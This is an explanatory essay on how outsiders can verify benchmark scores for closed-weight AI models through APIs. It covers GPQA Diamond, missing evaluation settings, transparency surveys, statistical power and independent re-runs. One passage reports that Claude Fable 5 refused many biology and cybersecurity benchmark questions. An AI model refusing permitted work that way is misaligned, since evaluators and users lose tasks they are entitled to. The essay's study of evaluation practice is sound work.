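# Verifying benchmark claims about closed-weight AI models: what outsiders can check through an API, and what it costs

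## Benchmark claims and what outsiders can observe

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of AI language models publish benchmark scores with each new release, and such scores have long influenced the direction of AI research. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a loss of interest in and funding for AI research, and a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the shift to deep learning.

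Many of the strongest current models are *closed-weight*, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters, called weights, private and lets others use the model only through its own service. Programs reach the model through an *API* (application programming interface), which accepts a text prompt and returns the model's output. The customer usually pays per *token*, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Each named model has its own API address, or *endpoint*. An outsider who doubts a published score can do little more than send questions to the endpoint and read the replies.

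### One published score, taken apart

In June 2025 Google DeepMind published a table of results for its closed-weight model Gemini 2.5 Pro, including a score of 86.4% on GPQA Diamond. This is a first-party score, meaning that the model's developer reported it, whereas a third-party score comes from someone else.

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA from 448 four-choice questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, as the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Random guessing would score about 25%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a score of 86.4% corresponds to about 171 correct answers.

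That was the best GPQA figure in Google's table in 2025, but it would not stand out now. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, at 96.3%. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning the top scores are too close together to separate one model from another (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). Google's older claim is still a useful example because its methodology note specifies some of what someone else would need to repeat the measurement.

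| What a complete claim has to fix | What Google stated for the 86.4% |
|---|---|
| Model version | The identifier gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05, called through Google's AI Studio API |
| Question set | GPQA Diamond, with no dataset revision or order of answer options |
| Prompt: the instructions wrapped around each question | Nothing |
| Sampling settings: how much randomness enters the choice of each token, mainly the "temperature" | "Default", without values |
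| Reasoning effort: how much working the model does before it answers | "Thinking" mode, without a token budget |
| Tools, such as web search or a code interpreter | Nothing on this line, though another line specifies "no tools" |
| Number of attempts | A single attempt per question, averaged over several trials "for smaller benchmarks", with no count |
| Scoring rule | Pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, with nothing on how the answer was read out of the reply |

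The missing prompt matters because there is no standard one. Evaluators run benchmarks with a *harness*, software that feeds the questions to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found four different GPQA Diamond prompts in four public harnesses, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. OpenAI wrote two of the prompts. One tells the model to think step by step and end with a line in a set format, while the other asks only for the letter of the answer. Epoch AI expects the choice to matter little for modern reasoning models on a simple test like GPQA Diamond.

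The number of attempts per question can change a score by several points. Google's table lists two GPQA scores for xAI's Grok 3 Beta: 80.2% for single attempts, and 84.6% when the model answered each question 64 times and the majority answer counted. It likewise lists 79.6% and 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both gaps are wider than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.1-point lead over OpenAI's o3, which ranks second on single attempts, so a reader who mixed the two kinds of score could easily get the ranking wrong. Google also took most of its rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports, each of which used its own prompt and settings.

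A fuller specification can be short. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page documents the dataset revision, the shuffling of options, the prompt template, the pattern used to extract answers, and the number of attempts per question (five, for a total of 990 scored answers). For benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent, such as by repairing a software project over many steps, the evaluator also has to name the *scaffold*, the software that lets the model act, along with its prompts, tools and step limits.

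### How a re-run works, and what stays hidden

A *re-run* is an outsider's repetition of a published evaluation on the model as served. The harness inserts each of the 198 questions into the prompt template and sends the result to the endpoint with the model's name, a temperature, a cap on output tokens and, if the API allows it, a level of reasoning effort. The reply contains the model's text and usually a count of the tokens used. The harness then searches the text for a pattern such as "Answer: C" and records whether the letter matches the answer key.

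Requests sometimes fail, so the evaluator needs a rule for failures as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 retries, after which a person reviews any question that still has no answer. A closed model may lose the point if every available API for it blocks a question, but Artificial Analysis considers the overall effect immaterial. Nine countries and the European Union have published joint guidance for third-party evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends starting with a small trial run, keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, and recording the model version, the provider and every setting.

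The evaluator should report the final average with a *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the average score over endless repeats of the test. If each repeat drew 198 new questions of the same kind, the standard error of an 86% score would be √(0.86 × 0.14 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. It would be smaller if the questions stayed the same, because a strong model gets many of them right every time.

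An evaluator using an API cannot inspect what happens between the request and the reply. The model's weights are hidden, and so is any system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer may add to each request. Filters may also screen inputs and outputs, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that black-box access does not let an auditor study them separately from the model. Reasoning models also produce long working before the final answer, which outside evaluators see only some of the time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

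The service may also route a request to a different model, such as a *fallback*, a usually weaker model that takes over when a safety filter flags the request. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused so many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that Vals AI used the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback in its evaluation, *Claude Fable 5*. GPQA was among the benchmarks most affected. Counting the refusals as failures cut the GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI disclosed the fallback, but a reader who saw only the higher score would attribute it to Fable 5 alone.

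An endpoint may change from month to month. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance after storing its weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) or changing a configuration, and that aggregate scores may not reveal the change. Even without such changes, the same prompt can produce different replies at temperature zero, because the provider processes requests in batches, which affects the arithmetic.

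### The contrast with open weights

Google also releases models whose weights anyone may download. Google DeepMind reports that one of these, Gemma 4 31B, scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond without tools. A sceptic can save the weights file, record a checksum (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and run the same weights next year. If the re-run scores 79%, the sceptic can rule out an unannounced change to the model and look for the cause in the prompt, the settings or the software that runs the model. A customer who gets 79% from a closed endpoint cannot rule out such a change, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test once the developer withdraws the endpoint.

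The advantage holds only for people who run the model themselves, which takes expensive hardware if the model is large. Many use a hosting company instead, and Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores for the same open models differed from host to host. Some hosts cut replies short. One route didn't pass the reasoning-effort setting to the model correctly, so all three levels performed alike. Outsiders also can't see an open-weight model's training data unless the developer publishes it.

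### Levels of access

Every paying customer has *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights, training data or internal activity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares it to the ordinary use of ChatGPT or Google Search.

Some APIs also return *log probabilities*, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to candidate next tokens. An evaluator can use them to see how close the model came to choosing B when it chose C, and to get a less noisy estimate from the same number of questions. Casper and colleagues classify this as *grey-box access*, which means any limited view of a model's inner workings. Charnock and colleagues note that logprobs can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's size and architecture, which gives developers a reason to limit access to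 them.

*Fine-tuning access* lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities it has but does not ordinarily show. A developer can offer this through an API without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning access as white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it with documents and other outside resources. *White-box access* in the strict sense means access to the weights, the activations (the values the model computes internally as it processes a prompt) and the gradients used in training.

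Access to documents and staff is separate from this ladder. Casper and colleagues call it *outside-the-box access*, which includes source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal evaluations. It can be more useful than the weights for checking a benchmark claim. For example, outsiders could not learn from the weights which prompt Google used in June 2025, but the right engineer could tell them.

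Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels for evaluators whom a developer admits: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They also treat time as a variable, since some evaluators get less than a week before a release. An ordinary customer is in a weaker position than an AL1 evaluator because the customer tests the commercial product after release, behind its safety filters and within its rate limits. There is disagreement about whether black-box access can support a serious audit.

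### Four separate questions

To "check" the 86.4% can mean four different things, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

Reproduction tests only whether someone else who runs the benchmark gets about the same score. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user of Google's developer forum reported scores 3 to 4 points below Google's with an OpenAI harness, and asked whether Google had used a different prompt, tools or a best-of-several rule. Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points and concluded that Google's figure did not differ significantly from its own. That test is probably lenient, because the standard error is about what 198 freshly drawn questions would produce, but both sides used the same questions.

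A re-run tests whatever model the service delivers that day, which may not be the model behind the published score. In 2025, a version of Google's Deep Think system achieved a gold-medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, states that the public model it covers was not the one that earned that result. Epoch AI also had to use the Gemini app for its tests because Deep Think had no API.

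People can misinterpret a score even when it is reproducible and belongs to the right model. The best-known reason is *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model recall answers instead of reasoning. A perfect re-run would reproduce the inflated score. One remedy is to keep the questions secret, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in the testing programme described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Comparisons with human scores can also mislead. Artificial Analysis describes GPQA Diamond as questions on which PhD experts achieve 65%, but that figure is for the wider GPQA set. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers got right, so the experts' score on it would be higher.

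Safety claims can be even harder to interpret from outside. In its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. The estimate is based on the distribution of conversations with an earlier model, and it applies to GPT-5.4 Thinking without OpenAI's other safeguards. Customers don't have access to those conversations or to the model without those safeguards.

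The checker must also pay for every token, often including reasoning that the API does not display, and for the hours spent debugging a harness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not specify which of its recommended practices an evaluator on a small budget should prioritize.

### Who needs the answers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into products among the readers of evaluation reports. These buyers first need to know whether the endpoint they are paying for now runs the model that was tested, and then whether the benchmark is relevant to their work. A firm that wants contracts summarised learns little from a score on graduate chemistry questions. A two-point gap between the published and reproduced scores would rarely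 change their decision.

Researchers who publish an experiment on a closed model need that version to remain available and unchanged so that later readers can query it. Charnock and colleagues list continued access to a model after newer ones have replaced it among the conditions for independent replication. Journalists work with shorter deadlines and smaller budgets. They often need to know whether a headline comparison is like-for-like, and they can check part of that by reading the footnotes, without querying the model.

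Cen and Alur count journalists, non-profits and regulators as third-party auditors if the audited company has not hired them. Unlike the others, a regulator may impose consequences such as a fine based on its findings, so it needs evidence that will survive a challenge. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The regulator would decide beforehand what error rate to tolerate, and whether to accept a developer's claim until an auditor refutes it or reject it until the developer supports it.

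## Surveys of what developers disclose about their evaluations

Google's methodology note for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the prompt, the token budget and the number of trials. Researchers have measured how common such omissions are, by company and by individual score.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents and used an AI agent to check the same documents for anything they had missed. Every company could dispute its scores.

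Twelve of the 13 developers published capability results when they released their model; the exception was Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Both publish their models' weights, so none of the eight closed-weight developers in the index did so. None of the 13 disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, which readers would need to know to judge contamination.

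Companies disclosed less about risks. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported risk evaluations at release, but only IBM included code and prompts. Six companies, including Amazon, Mistral and xAI, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring model versions, which makes it harder for customers to know which version a score belongs to.

The average total fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. I would not take that drop as strong evidence of growing secrecy, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several stricter and assessed a different set of companies.

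### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual scores. In June 2026 its database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. The results come from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community repository with a common format for evaluation data. Converters translate the logs of popular harnesses into that format, scripts copy scores from leaderboards, and contributors upload the rest.

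Software then splits each record into single scores. One record for OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, becomes five benchmark scores and an average. The software also matches different spellings of the same name, so "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model. Each combination of model, benchmark and metric counts once, and the database had 50,461 of them.

To reproduce an ordinary benchmark result, an outsider needs to know at least the temperature and the cap on output tokens. For a result from an agentic test, they also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues flag a result if any required field is empty, and they flagged 96.5% of results. The token cap was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits.

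The database had scores from both the developer and an outsider for only 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, while 98.2% of all pairs had scores from a single party. For those 180 pairs, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' records had 0.0%. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points on a test scored from 0 to 100) in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%.

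### How far to trust the counts

A developer may have published a setting even if the database field for it is empty. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes its methodology on a separate page from its scores, so a script that copied only the scores would miss it. A developer may also give a temperature on page 40 of a PDF. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their source is a growing repository, not a complete record of public reporting.

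The same problem affects the comparison between 0.0% and 16.6%. Harness logs can include settings automatically, whereas a table in a launch announcement usually has only scores. An exact zero across 180 pairs may reflect how first-party scores entered the database as much as what developers wrote. The transparency index's researchers read the documents themselves and also found that developers rarely publish enough to repeat a test. The direction of the finding is probably right, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

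The minimum is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Some APIs for reasoning models do not let the caller choose a temperature, so a result reported without one may not be leaving anything out. A result can also pass without a prompt, a reasoning setting or a random seed, but nobody could repeat it exactly from a temperature and a token cap alone, so not all of the 3.5% of results that passed are reproducible.

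Most of the single reporters behind the 98.2% figure are outsiders, often leaderboards that test many models, so the figure does not measure the share of scores reported only by the developer. That share was 15.1% in the agentic category, 12.5% in the general category and 0.8% in the safety category.

The 51.9% figure needs the most care, since the same paper reports that scores diverged for only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter. The denominators differ because roughly 900 pairs had several reporters, but only 181 groups had scores that the software could compare across organisations. The five-point threshold also does not account for sampling error. If two evaluators each drew 198 fresh questions for a model that scores 86%, their results would differ by more than five points about 15% of the time by chance alone, and less often if they used the same questions.

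Some of the divergence may come from treating different models or benchmarks as the same one. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the matching software was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. One of the paper's examples is Llama 3.2, which scores 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different sizes.

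The research group behind the paper also runs a live dashboard, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, which showed quite different numbers in November 2026.

| Measure | Paper, June 2026 | Dashboard, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| Missing at least one required setting | 96.5% | 78% |
| Missing the output length | 95.6% | 77% |
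| Missing the temperature ("decoding" on the dashboard) | 93.9% | 76% |
| Divergence between reporting parties | 51.9% | 21% |

Developers did not necessarily become more open in five months. The database nearly tripled in size, and a few large uploads with complete logs would lower the share of missing settings even if no company changed its habits. The definitions also changed, since the dashboard counts setup items "that apply" to a result, while the paper used a fixed list. Citations of either set of figures should include the date.

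Reuel and colleagues also highlight a median documentation score of 10.7% per benchmark, but this mostly measures their database's coverage. They fill in much of the documentation from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which they had for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%.

### What a re-runner would have to guess

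One of the paper's sample records shows the problem. In April 2026 the company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond and got 84.3%. Kimi is an open-weight model and Writer is a third party, so this result should be easier to check than a developer's claim about a closed model. The table lists the settings someone would need to repeat the test.

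| Setting | In the minimum for reproduction? | In Writer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | No | Kimi-K2-Thinking, run with the serving software SGLang |
| Question set | No | A named copy of GPQA Diamond, without a revision number |
| Harness and version | Agentic tests only | Writer's own harness, wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Temperature | Yes | Empty |
| Cap on output tokens | Yes | Empty |
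| Other sampling settings, such as top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | No | Empty |
| Reasoning setting | No | Empty |
| Prompt template, with any worked examples | No | Empty |
| Order of answer options | No | Nothing |
| Attempts per question | No | Nothing |
| Scoring rule | No | Accuracy, with nothing on how the harness finds the answer in a reply |
| Random seed, hardware and numerical precision | No | Nothing |
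| Plan and limits on the run | Agentic tests only | Does not apply |
| Grading model and its instructions, if a model marks the answers | No | Does not apply |

The recorded score is exactly 167 out of 198, so Writer probably counted one answer per question, though that answer could have been the majority choice among several attempts. The undisclosed token cap is more worrying, because a reasoning model that hits the cap before it states an answer will normally lose the point. Someone who re-runs the test and guesses too low a cap would get a lower score than Writer did.

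With a closed model, outsiders also cannot be sure what the endpoint serves. The database had 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI reported 27 of them, and only 11 of the 213 included both a temperature and a token cap. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 98.9% came from Artificial Analysis, but elsewhere the same paper gives Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 as 99.4%. The two figures may come from different reasoning settings, but a reader cannot tell from the numbers.

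### Reporting on bias and harm

Developers publish even less about social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. It covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators.

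Annotators scored each source from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. First-party reporting averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. On bias, Google's own reporting averaged 2.0, Anthropic's 1.22 and Alibaba's 0, while outside evaluations of each company's models averaged 2.8.

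The method exaggerates the contrast between first-party and third-party marks. The researchers gave a developer 0 for every topic it skipped, but they found outside studies by searching for those topics, so an outsider who never looked at bias could not lower the third-party average for bias. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, and such papers tend to describe their methods. The marks measure how much a source explains, so a badly designed bias test could still earn a 3. Even without the comparison, a first-party average near 1 means that a typical report contains little more than an assurance, with no number for anyone to check.

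*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also found that reporting on bias had declined. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined similarly. The overall figures are noisier because each quarter's average depends on which companies released models. The average score for bias was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third.

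Outsiders can fill in some of what developers leave out by testing a model's outputs for bias themselves. They can't measure data workers' pay this way, and only about 8% of first-party reports covered such labour. OpenAI did publish fairness results for GPT-3.5, but only about a year and a half after release, when many customers had already chosen it.

### Why developers withhold details

The same study includes ten interviews, mostly with people who build or evaluate models. One employee of a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Others gave practical reasons,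 such as too few research staff and the time needed to design a meaningful test where none exists.

One company that declined to take part in the transparency index told Wan and colleagues that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

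Wan and colleagues also suggest their own explanations. Capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk evaluation could help someone who later sues over harm. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little about training data, which may also discourage them from reporting its overlap with test questions. These motives are plausible, but the researchers inferred them without any admission from the companies.

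Few of these reasons explain why a developer would leave out the temperature or token cap. A company might reasonably keep the prompts for a test on biological weapons private, or protect a secret question set from contamination. But for a public test such as GPQA Diamond, the sampling settings would fit in a footnote and reveal almost nothing to a competitor. Developers seem more likely to omit them because they are a low priority than to keep them secret, and a customer or regulator could easily test this by asking for the settings.

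## Independent re-runs of published scores

Someone who has obtained or guessed the settings can run the test again. The result is an estimate, and the size of its error depends largely on the number of questions.

### What 198 questions can detect

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of a correct answer and n is the number of unrelated questions. A score of 85% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. On fresh sets of 198 similar questions, the same model, tested without mistakes, would score between roughly 80% and 90% about 95% of the time.

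Suppose a developer claims 85% and the true figure is 80%. An outsider treats the claim as a fixed number and rejects it if the re-run differs from it by more than chance would produce 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching the overstatement, which statisticians call 80% power, the outsider needs this many questions:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / 0.05]² ≈ 430

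The first square root reflects the spread of scores if the claim is true, and the second reflects the spread if the model's true score is 80%. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, fewer than half that many. An outsider using it would catch the 5-point overstatement about half the time, and would have an 80% chance only if the overstatement reached about 7.5 points. Catching a 2.5-point overstatement with an 80% chance would take about 1,660 questions. An outsider who looks only for scores that are too high can use a one-sided test, but would still need about 340 questions to catch the 5-point overstatement.

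These figures apply to the question of how well the model does on questions of this kind in general. It is easier to check whether the developer reported what it measured, because both parties use the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to be easy for the model, the developer's score and the outsider's score rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The only error left in that difference is run-to-run noise, which arises because a model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

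Suppose a model always answers 80% of the questions on a 198-question test correctly and 10% incorrectly, and has an even chance on the remaining 10%. Its average score is 85%, and only the last group adds noise between runs. The standard error of one run is √(0.10 × 0.25 / 198), or about 1.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about 1.6. A 5-point gap would then be about three standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise further, but each run costs as much as the first. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually average between 8 and 32 runs on tests like GPQA Diamond. With eight runs on each side, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.6 points.

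Scores can vary by several points even when the model stays the same. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with a single implementation varied about as much. A customer who runs the test once and gets 75% instead of 80% doesn't yet have enough evidence to accuse anyone.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

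Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model was the best it had tested from that developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
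| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and the lowest p-value is 0.32. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not reported a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores were self-reported.

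Six of those seven are slightly above Epoch AI's. If gaps were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the seven would be positive about 6% of the time. The gaps average 1.1 points, and a t-test, which also accounts for their sizes, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Seven models is a very small sample, and Epoch AI did not test for this pattern. Still, a small upward bias seems more likely than none. It could arise without dishonesty, since developers know which prompts and settings suit their own models.

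Epoch AI's tests could not have detected a gap that small in any single model, because a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant.

Epoch AI also considered whether developers had run each question many times and scored the majority answer, and found no evidence of it. In Google's table, majority voting raised the score by about 4 points. The test for a single model could easily have missed an increase of that size, but if all seven developers had used majority voting, the average gap would be far above 1.1 points.

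### The 194 pairs

A larger comparison found a much bigger gap. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), matched developers' scores with independent scores for 194 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.51 to 6.55), according to SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026).

Donahue drew on three collections: Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests; Epoch AI's database, which mixes outside and developer-reported scores; and LLM Stats, which gathers scores from developers' papers and announcements. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model matched the different names for the same model or benchmark. If it was less than 85% confident in a match, it repeated the task three times, and matches on which it disagreed were reviewed by hand or rejected. Further checks covered the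 benchmark's version and the evaluation setup. Most of the data dropped out because only one source had measured a given benchmark, and just 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both developers and outside evaluators.

The project's descriptions of the result conflict. *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis, and calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean". The gap is far below the mean of 5.0 points, but it could be close to the median. SPAR reports that the distribution is skewed to the right, meaning that some large positive gaps raise the mean. For example, if three quarters of the pairs had a gap of 1 point and the rest had a gap of 17, the mean would be 5.0.

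If Donahue treated the 194 pairs as independent, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The gap between the two scores must therefore be far from the mean in many pairs, and some developers' scores were probably well below the independent ones. The pairs are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same models and benchmarks appear in several of them, so the true interval is probably wider than the published one.

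Both findings can be correct. Epoch AI looked at one simple multiple-choice test and mostly at flagship models, while Donahue averaged over 15 benchmarks and many more models. Epoch AI's data rule out a 5-point average gap on GPQA Diamond for the models it covers, because the average gap for the seven self-reported scores is nearly four standard errors below 5 points. If Donahue's mean is right, most of that gap has to come from other benchmarks or other models, and benchmarks with more complicated setups are the obvious ones to check.

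Some of the 5-point gap may also come from Donahue's method. His audit identified 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning variants when choosing which model versions to compare, and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. Comparing a reasoning variant with an ordinary one could easily produce a gap of 10 points or more. SPAR calls the gap "over-reporting", which the data don't fully support. Artificial Analysis uses one standardized setup for every model, whereas a developer can choose the setup that suits its own, so their scores can differ even if both report what they measured.

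The project is mainly about how far apart US and Chinese AI are. Donahue found no significant difference in reporting gaps between the two countries' developers. The p-value is 0.29 on the project's home page and 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026). Neither figure shows that the two groups are equally accurate, because a difference of less than about 3 points would usually not reach significance even if the pairs were split evenly between the countries. The data are still evidence against treating Chinese developers' scores as uniquely unreliable. Donahue puts the US lead at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric, so comparing one side's self-reported scores with the other side's independent ones could create or erase much of it.

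### Scaffolds, interfaces and errors

On agentic benchmarks, the scaffold matters more than anything else an evaluator chooses. Scaffolds give the model different tools and instructions, which can make the same benchmark a rather different task. On SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real software problems, and a test suite checks its code. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both effects are several times larger than the standard error of a 500-question test, about 2 points.

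Using the same plain scaffold for every model makes comparison easier, but it may understate what a model can do in the product its developer built for it. Tuning the scaffold for each model avoids that problem, but the evaluator may end up tuning it to the benchmark as well.

A model's score can also depend on the interface used to reach it. Many companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, which makes it convenient for testing many models with one program. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. On tau-bench, in which the model works with a simulated user, the Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the Chat Completions format. Both developers have an interest in steering customers towards their own interfaces, but anyone with an account can check the figures.

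Some gaps in scores come from technical failures. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open-weight models, it counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. Hosts that limited the rate of requests lost a substantial number of points this way. Others returned empty replies or set a lower cap on output than they advertised. At high effort, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and several hosts did not allow that many. Hosts had more trouble with new models than with established ones, and evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test the new ones. Customers of a closed model usually have fewer hosts to choose from, but they can also run into rate limits, timeouts and cut-off replies.

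Developers also have technical trouble running benchmarks. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Most of these errors lower a score, so a careless re-run tends to make an honest developer look dishonest. An outsider who gets a much lower number should read the failed replies before judging the developer.

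### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it said o3 could solve over 25% of them with heavy use of computing power to answer. Other models at the time solved less than 2%. Customers could not yet use o3, so nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim.

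OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI ran it on FrontierMath within days and got about 10%. Many readers took the result as evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated.

The gap of about 15 points is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290 from a later version of the benchmark, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for the difference. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more computing power per problem, or that the different problem sets may have affected the results. An OpenAI employee added that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested o3 in December on its own reasoning benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested and that every available version used less computing power.

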